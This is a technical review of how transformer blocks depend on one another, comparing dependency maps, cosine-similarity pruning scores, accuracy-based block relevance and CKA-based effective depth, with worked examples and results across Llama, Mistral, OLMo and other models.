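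Later blocks may also behave differently once the stream has changed. Salfati fitted a linear rule that predicts a block's contribution from its input. In Mistral 7B, the rule explained 17% of the variation in the first block's contribution and 93% in the last block's. Replacing the last block with such a rule raised perplexity by only 1.71. But the blocks looked nearly linear only while the blocks before them were intact. When Salfati replaced five blocks one after another, the share explained fell from 94% to 60%, and perplexity rose by 151.

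Each of these replacements approximated the real block, so it should have disturbed the stream less than a skip would. An entry in a dependency map may therefore measure how the later block reacts to strange input, which could differ from how it normally responds to the earlier block's contribution. However, part of the damage in Salfati's experiment came from the errors of all five replacements adding up in the stream.

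A simple check is to remove only a tenth of the earlier block's contribution. If removing all of it changes the later block about ten times as much, the later block probably responds in the same way however much is removed. Patrawala and colleagues found a nearly proportional response, which suggests that this holds at least for neighbouring blocks.

### Removing one intermediate result

Stronger evidence of use comes from removing a single result and checking whether the next step of the computation fails. Arora, Liu and colleagues (2026) did this with Llama 3.1 8B in *Causal and Interpretable Structures in LLM Compositional Tasks*. A prompt might say that an event runs between January 13 and March 13, and that this is the same length of time as between May 13 and a date the model has to complete. If the three months are A, B and C, the model has to compute B − A and add it to C, which gives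 July here. The correct month was among the model's three most likely answers 85% of the time.

They ran every combination of months and averaged the streams at the last token to separate what depends on each month from what depends on combinations. The part for the pair A and B is

h(A, B) = average over all C − overall average − h(A) − h(B)

where h(A) is the average stream for a given A minus the overall average, and h(B) is the same for B. What remains after subtracting all the single-month and pair parts depends on all three months together.

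In the middle of the model, the pair part is arranged by interval, so January to March has nearly the same vector as June to August. At block 18, counting from 0, the three-month part becomes arranged by the answer. Subtracting the pair part reduced accuracy most around blocks 15 to 17, while subtracting the three-month part reduced it from block 18 on. When Arora and colleagues subtracted the pair part at block 15, the three-month part did not form later, so the later blocks evidently need the interval to work out the answer.

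The controls make this more convincing than a high entry in a map. The parts for the pairs B and C, and C and A, are also arranged by interval, but subtracting them hardly affected accuracy. So the model doesn't fail just because some organized part of its stream is missing. The team also replaced the vector for one interval with the vector for a longer one, and the answer moved by the corresponding number of months. Vectors from questions about hours also restored accuracy on months. These replacements use values that the model produces on other questions, so an unfamiliar stream is unlikely to explain the results.

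Arora and colleagues found the same progression in six other models, but the method needs a task whose intermediate results are known in advance. The pair part is also a property of the whole stream, to which many blocks may have contributed, so the experiment shows that blocks after block 15 use the interval but not which earlier block computed it.

### Maps of neurons and heads

A block-level entry combines the effects of thousands of neurons and often dozens of heads into one number. It can be low even if one neuron in the later block depends entirely on the earlier block, because the other neurons make up most of the contribution. A high entry doesn't show which parts of the two blocks are connected.

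Knittel and Pfister (2026), in *Sparse Inter-Layer Dependencies of Transformer FFN Neurons*, trace what drives each feed-forward neuron in the GPT-2 family and Qwen2.5. A neuron multiplies the normalized stream by its input weights, so its input is a sum with one term for each earlier neuron and each dimension of attention output. They score the terms by

relevance = (alignment)² × variance of the earlier part's activation

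where alignment is the dot product of the earlier part's output vector and the neuron's input weights. An earlier neuron with an alignment of 2 that is always at 10 adds 20 every time, but its relevance is 0 because it never varies. One with an alignment of 0.5 and a variance of 4 has a relevance of 1. The score therefore leaves out the constants that can dominate a map made by skipping.

To test the scores, Knittel and Pfister kept only the most relevant terms and set the others to their averages. A small subset was enough to keep a neuron's activation close to normal. When they did this for all layers at once, perplexity stayed close to normal as long as they didn't replace too many terms. Neurons depended most on nearby layers, which is consistent with the diagonal band in NVIDIA's map. However, the score covers only direct effects and rates each term separately.

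Wang (2026), in *The Communication Map of a Transformer*, uses the weights alone. For a part that writes to the stream through a matrix W and a later part that reads it through a matrix R, the coupling is

C = ‖RW‖ / (‖R‖ ‖W‖)

where the length of a matrix is the square root of the sum of its squared entries. For two neurons, this is the size of the cosine between the direction one writes and the direction the other reads. In a stream with d dimensions, randomly oriented parts have an average C² of exactly 1/d, so Wang can compare every pair with chance. Between 70% and 89% of head pairs were far from it, some strongly coupled and others oriented to avoid each other.

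For each pair of heads, Wang also calculates two separate measures: how strongly the earlier head's output can influence where the later head attends, and how strongly it can influence what the later head copies from there. A block-level entry can't separate these two effects. The strongest couplings include the known induction circuits, though Wang built the map without reference to any task. Removing one group of closely coupled heads reduced a model's ability to continue repeated patterns by 94.7%.

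This map requires no removal, so self-repair and unfamiliar streams can't distort it. But it shows only which connections the weights allow, not which ones the model uses on a given text. Ahmad and colleagues provide some evidence that the weights are related to what the model uses. In their four models, the alignment between the main neurons' output and a later component's input weights predicted how strongly that component responded, with rank correlations between 0.55 and 0.82. Their alignment score has no sign, so it can't show whether the component passes the signal on or counteracts it.

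## OLMo's block 16 and the limits of similarity scores

Many claims that language models contain redundant blocks rest on the cosine distance between a block's input and output, which takes far less computation than a dependency map. But a small distance doesn't guarantee that a block can be removed with little harm. Block 16 of OLMo, an open model with 32 blocks, barely changes the direction of the residual stream, yet Hinostroza and colleagues found that removing it cut average accuracy on ten datasets by 66%.

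### Deleting the blocks that change least

Men, Xu and colleagues (2024), in *ShortGPT*, called the score Block Influence:

BI = 1 − average of (X · f(X)) / (‖X‖ ‖f(X)‖)

Here X is one token's stream before the block, f(X) is the stream after it, and the average is over all tokens in a set of texts. They deleted the lowest-scoring blocks without retraining. Removing 10 of Llama 2 13B's 40 blocks lowered its MMLU score only from 55.0 to 52.2 (54.69 in the paper's main results table).

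The method did more damage than the MMLU score showed. When Men and colleagues deleted about 27% of Llama 2 7B, its MMLU score fell only from 45.39 to 43.96, but its news summarization score fell from 19.40 to 0.67.

Gromov, Tirumala and colleagues (2025), in *The Unreasonable Ineffectiveness of the Deeper Layers*, deleted several consecutive blocks at once. They chose the stretch with the smallest angle between its input and its output at the last token, then briefly fine-tuned the model to repair the damage. The Llama 2 models kept most of their MMLU score until they had lost roughly half their blocks, then fell to the level of guessing. But Llama 2 70B got worse at math word problems (GSM8K) and everyday reasoning (HellaSwag) with any deletion.

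Gromov and colleagues explain why similarity might be a good guide to which blocks can be removed. The final stream is a sum of contributions, and a model could lose a few of them if they were independent, but each block's input includes the outputs of earlier blocks. If the stream changes slowly, however, the block after a deleted one still receives almost the same input. *FoldGPT* (2024) goes further and takes a similarity above 0.9 as a sign of a block's "minimal role in the information transmission path".

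The weak point is the assumption that a small change in the stream stays small. Song, Oh and colleagues (*SLEB*, 2024) tried the same score on two models from Meta's OPT family and found that perplexity rose sharply as they deleted blocks. They suspected that later blocks amplify small changes, especially those made early in the model. They switched to measuring the model's loss with each block removed, and repeated the measurement after every deletion.

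### A three-block counterexample

Hinostroza and colleagues proved that for any set of distinct texts with assigned answers, and any positive score, however small, one can construct a transformer that answers every text correctly and whose lowest-scoring block has exactly that score. Removing that block makes every answer wrong.

The simplest version has three blocks and a stream with three entries. The model gives answer A if the first entry is larger than the second, and answer B otherwise. It never uses the third entry. The correct answer is always A. With particular numbers filled in, the model computes:

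| | Adds | Stream afterwards | Cosine distance, input to output |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | | (0, 0.1, 0) | |
| Block 1 | (0, 0, 100) | (0, 0.1, 100) | 0.999 |
| Block 2 | (0.1, 0, 0) | (0.1, 0.1, 100) | 0.0000005 |
| Block 3 | (10, 0, −100) | (10.1, 0.1, 0) | 0.999 |

Block 3 adds 100 times the first entry to that entry and subtracts 100 from the third. Without block 2, the first entry is 0, so block 3 adds nothing to it. The stream ends at (0, 0.1, 0), and the model outputs B.

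The construction needs both amplification and an entry that does not affect the output. Amplification makes block 2's tiny contribution determine the answer. Blocks 1 and 3 have high scores because block 1 writes a large number to the unused entry and block 3 subtracts it. Removing block 1 would not change any answer, even though its score is 0.999.

The general proof works the same way. Block 2 adds a weak signal for the correct answer, and block 3 strengthens it while adding a weak signal for a wrong answer. If block 2 is removed, only the signal for the wrong answer remains.

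### How well the score predicts damage

A proof that such a model can exist doesn't show that training produces anything like it. So Hinostroza and colleagues removed the 28 middle blocks in each of Pythia, Mistral and OLMo, one at a time, and measured accuracy on ten datasets. They didn't test the first two and last two blocks of each model, which are clearly important and would have stood out.

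The correlation between the cosine score and the change in accuracy was −0.46 in Pythia, −0.23 in Mistral and −0.15 in OLMo. We would expect a negative correlation, since removing a block that changes the stream more should reduce accuracy more. Squaring the correlations shows that, in a straight-line fit, the score accounts for about 21%, 5% and 2% of the variation in accuracy change, respectively.

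Some of the weakness comes from differences between tasks. A block's cosine score is almost the same on every dataset, but the damage from removing it varies a lot. For example, removing OLMo's block 14 lowered accuracy by about 41% on math instructions but only about 1% on programming instructions, so no single ranking of the blocks could fit both.

They also compared the blocks' ranks by cosine score with their ranks by damage. The two ranks differed in 93.8% of cases. A random ordering of 28 blocks would, on average, give the wrong rank in 27 cases out of 28, or 96.4%, so an exact match is too strict a test to reveal much. Their count of substantial errors, 53.6% of cases, is more informative, though it depends on how large an error had to be to count as substantial.

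OLMo's block 16 is the clearest case of a block that turns the hidden state only slightly but whose removal greatly lowers accuracy. Without it, the model did no better than chance on ARC-Challenge, a set of difficult school science questions. Hinostroza and colleagues see this as amplification in a real model. That is plausible, but they measured only the turn and the drop in accuracy, not what happened in between. The row for block 16 in a dependency map would be a good test. If later blocks amplify the effect of removing block 16, their contributions should change more and more along the row.

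### Scoring blocks by accuracy

Hinostroza and colleagues propose scoring a block by the accuracy that the model loses without it:

relevance = 1 − (accuracy without the block − chance) / (full accuracy − chance)

If accuracy without the block falls below chance, it is counted as equal to chance. For a model that scores 75% on a four-choice test and 42% after the removal, the relevance is 1 − (42 − 25)/(75 − 25) = 0.66. The 66% for block 16 is probably on this scale, so it would mean that removing the block loses about two thirds of the model's accuracy above chance, not 66 percentage points.

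This score includes amplification, because the whole model runs after the removal, and it excludes changes that don't affect the answer. It also works better than cosine distance for choosing blocks to delete. Hinostroza and colleagues deleted a quarter of Llama 3 8B, choosing the blocks separately for each of eight tests. The average test score fell from 69.99 to 67.49 with their method and to 59.54 with cosine distance. On HellaSwag, the model's accuracy stayed above 75% after it lost 22% of its blocks. So the immediate drop that Gromov and colleagues saw on this test may be partly due to which blocks they removed, rather than to the model needing every block.

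The accuracy score, however, depends much more on the choice of texts. When the team chose blocks using general web text instead of the tests' training questions, the accuracy score's average was only 50.23, against 59.69 for cosine distance. *Rethinking Layer Redundancy in Large Language Models* also found that different objectives lead to different deletions, and suggests there may be no universal ranking of layers. Choosing a quarter of the blocks takes 4.6 hours on average with the accuracy score, compared with less than nine minutes with cosine distance.

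Fine-tuning after deletion hides much of the difference between the methods. After the team removed a quarter of the blocks and fine-tuned, the model pruned with its method scored 60.5% of the way from guessing to a perfect score, and the one pruned by cosine distance scored 59.6%. Gromov and colleagues similarly found that, after fine-tuning, deleting the deepest blocks except the last worked about as well as choosing blocks by similarity. A good score after fine-tuning is therefore poor evidence that the deleted blocks did little.

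Accuracy can't show how blocks are linked. Suppose removing either of two blocks reduces a model to guessing, so both have a relevance of 1. The later block may depend on a number that the earlier one computes, or the two may supply separate facts that are combined only in the final answer. A dependency map could distinguish these cases, because removing the earlier block should change the later block's contribution far more in the first case.

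Recomputing the score after each deletion reveals some interactions between blocks. Block 23 of Mistral had been lowering accuracy on math instructions. When Hinostroza and colleagues removed it, block 31 became less important, perhaps because block 31 had been correcting block 23. Accuracy was 0.22 when they deleted the eight lowest-ranked blocks at once, and 0.44 when they recomputed the score after every deletion, which changed the choice of blocks.

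But these interactions have no direction, because removing block A always changes the effect of removing block B by the same number of percentage points as removing B changes the effect of removing A. Removing a late block of Mistral sometimes made earlier blocks more relevant, although it can't have changed anything they computed in a single forward pass.

### Similar states from unrelated contributions

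The states before and after a block can also be similar when the block isn't redundant. If every block adds a vector of the same length, at right angles to all the others, then no block repeats another's work. Yet after ten such vectors, the eleventh turns the sum by only 17.5 degrees, a cosine distance of 0.047. After forty, the next one turns it by 9 degrees, a distance of 0.012. From the sixth vector on, the similarity between input and output is above 0.9, the level that *FoldGPT* associates with a minimal role.

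Gahtan, Galil and Bronstein (2026), in *The Residual Stream's Effective Depth*, worked out how much similarity addition produces across a whole model. They average the stream over each of 10,000 passages after every block, then use CKA to compare how similarly the streams arrange the passages. With ρ(k) for the average CKA between streams k blocks apart, the effective depth of a model with L blocks is

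D = L / (1 + 2 · Σ (1 − k/L) · ρ(k)), summed over k = 1, …, L − 1

Equivalently, D is 1 divided by the average entry in an L-by-L table of the similarities between every pair of streams, including each stream with itself. If all the streams are identical, the average is 1 and so is D. If they are completely unrelated, the diagonal entries are 1 and the rest are 0, so the average is 1/L and D is L.

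Now suppose that the contributions are unrelated but equally strong, and the stream is their sum. The stream after block i contains i of the j contributions in the stream after block j, and their CKA is i/j. For three blocks, the table is:

| | After block 1 | After block 2 | After block 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| After block 1 | 1 | 1/2 | 1/3 |
| After block 2 | 1/2 | 1 | 2/3 |
| After block 3 | 1/3 | 2/3 | 1 |

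The entries add up to 6, so their average is 2/3 and the effective depth is 1.5. With L blocks, the effective depth is 2L / (L + 1), which is always below 2. An 80-block model whose blocks all did unrelated work would have an effective depth of 1.98. It would be a mistake to divide this by 80 and conclude that the model uses 2.5% of its depth.

Gahtan and colleagues measured sixteen models and found that fifteen were below this reference value. Six of the sixteen were:

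| Model | Blocks | Effective depth | Reference | Below reference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia-1.4B | 24 | 1.42 | 1.92 | 26% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 32 | 1.47 | 1.94 | 24% |
| Mistral 7B | 32 | 1.54 | 1.94 | 21% |
| OLMo-2 13B | 40 | 1.18 | 1.95 | 40% |
| Qwen3.5 27B | 64 | 1.34 | 1.97 | 32% |
| Gemma 3 12B | 48 | 2.30 | 1.96 | −18% |

Only the gap below the reference needs an explanation beyond addition. Unequal contribution sizes don't explain it, because the gap remained when Gahtan and colleagues included the measured sizes in the reference. When they also included the measured similarity between contributions, the predicted effective depth fell below the real one in every model. They conclude that the gap comes largely from related contributions. In Llama 3.1 8B, the contributions of neighbouring blocks have an average CKA similarity of 0.81.

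Two blocks can make related contributions without depending on each other. Both could read the same early feature and each add something determined by it, with neither using the other's result. High CKA is also compatible with Patrawala and colleagues' finding that neighbouring blocks partly oppose each other, because reversing the direction of every vector in one set doesn't change CKA.

Effective depth describes a whole model and is a bad guide to individual blocks. Gahtan and colleagues removed eight blocks from Llama 3.1 8B, which had a perplexity of 4.6. Perplexity rose to 56.1 when they chose the blocks by Block Influence, and to 487,295 when they chose by each block's effect on effective depth. So Block Influence can still be a quick way to choose which blocks to delete, even though a low score doesn't show that a block does nothing important.

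### Very large activations at the first token

Gemma 3 12B, the one model above the reference, is there largely because of massive activations at the first token. In Llama 3.1 8B, such activations make the first token's stream up to 310 times as long as the others. At that length, the first token accounts for about 38% of the summed length of all the streams in a 512-token passage, so it can strongly affect an average over the passage. The activations appear after an early block, which probably makes the streams before and after that block look less alike and so raises the effective depth.

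Gahtan and colleagues checked this by measuring only the second token. Llama 3.1 8B went from 24% below the reference to 41% below, and Gemma 3 12B went from 18% above to 42% below. When they instead gave every token's stream the same length before averaging, all sixteen models were below the reference.

Block Influence has nearly the opposite problem, because it weights every token equally. A cosine distance can't exceed 2, so the first token of a 4,096-token text can raise a block's average by at most 0.0005. The score may miss the main effect of the block that writes the massive activation, even though Oh and colleagues found that Llama 3.1 405B fails without it.

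*Garbage Attention in Large Language Models* (2026) reports that removing heads that attend strongly to the first token hardly changes accuracy, and that these heads are concentrated in deeper layers. This could be one reason why deep blocks often seem expendable, even though the activation that causes this attention is essential.

### Which objections apply to dependency maps

Neither Hinostroza and colleagues nor Gahtan and colleagues work out what their objections mean for dependency maps, which compare contributions rather than states. The following is an inference from their examples.

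Amplification remains a problem, though a smaller one. In the three-block model, skipping block 2 changes block 3's contribution from (10, 0, −100) to (0, 0, −100). The map entry is 0.005 by cosine distance and 0.10 by relative change. The cosine entry is about 10,000 times block 2's input-output score because the map measures the effect after block 3 has amplified it, but it is still low for a link that determines every answer. In a real model, amplification could take many blocks, so a low entry for the next block doesn't rule out a large effect later in the model. The rest of the row would usually show that effect, unless the amplification happens only in the final normalization and final matrix, which the map doesn't cover.

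Dimensions that the output ignores can make a link between blocks look less or more important than it is. The −100 in block 3's contribution makes the loss of the important 10 look minor. Now suppose that block 3 erases whatever it finds in the third entry instead of always subtracting 100. Skipping block 1 then changes block 3's contribution from (10, 0, −100) to (10, 0, 0). The final stream is exactly the same, but the map's entry for this irrelevant link is a cosine distance of 0.90, compared with 0.005 for the decisive link from block 2. The map correctly shows that block 3 responds to block 1, but not whether this response matters for the answer. One could check by restoring block 3's original contribution during the skip and seeing whether the answer changes.

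Comparing contributions removes most of the similarity that comes from addition, because a block's contribution is its output minus its input. A map also compares the same block in two runs, so similarity between different blocks' contributions doesn't by itself make an entry high or low. Subtracting the input also removes most of a massive activation, which is present in the stream at nearly every depth but only in the contributions of the few blocks that write or erase it. Skipping a block that writes a massive activation still changes the input of every later block, as the row for block 5 in NVIDIA's map probably shows.

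Addition still weakens the entries late in a map, because each contribution becomes a smaller part of the stream as the stream grows. If all blocks respond equally strongly to a given change in their input's direction, halving a contribution's relative size should halve the relative-change entries and reduce the cosine entries to about a quarter. Dividing each relative-change entry by the angle by which skipping the earlier block turned the later block's input would roughly correct for this.
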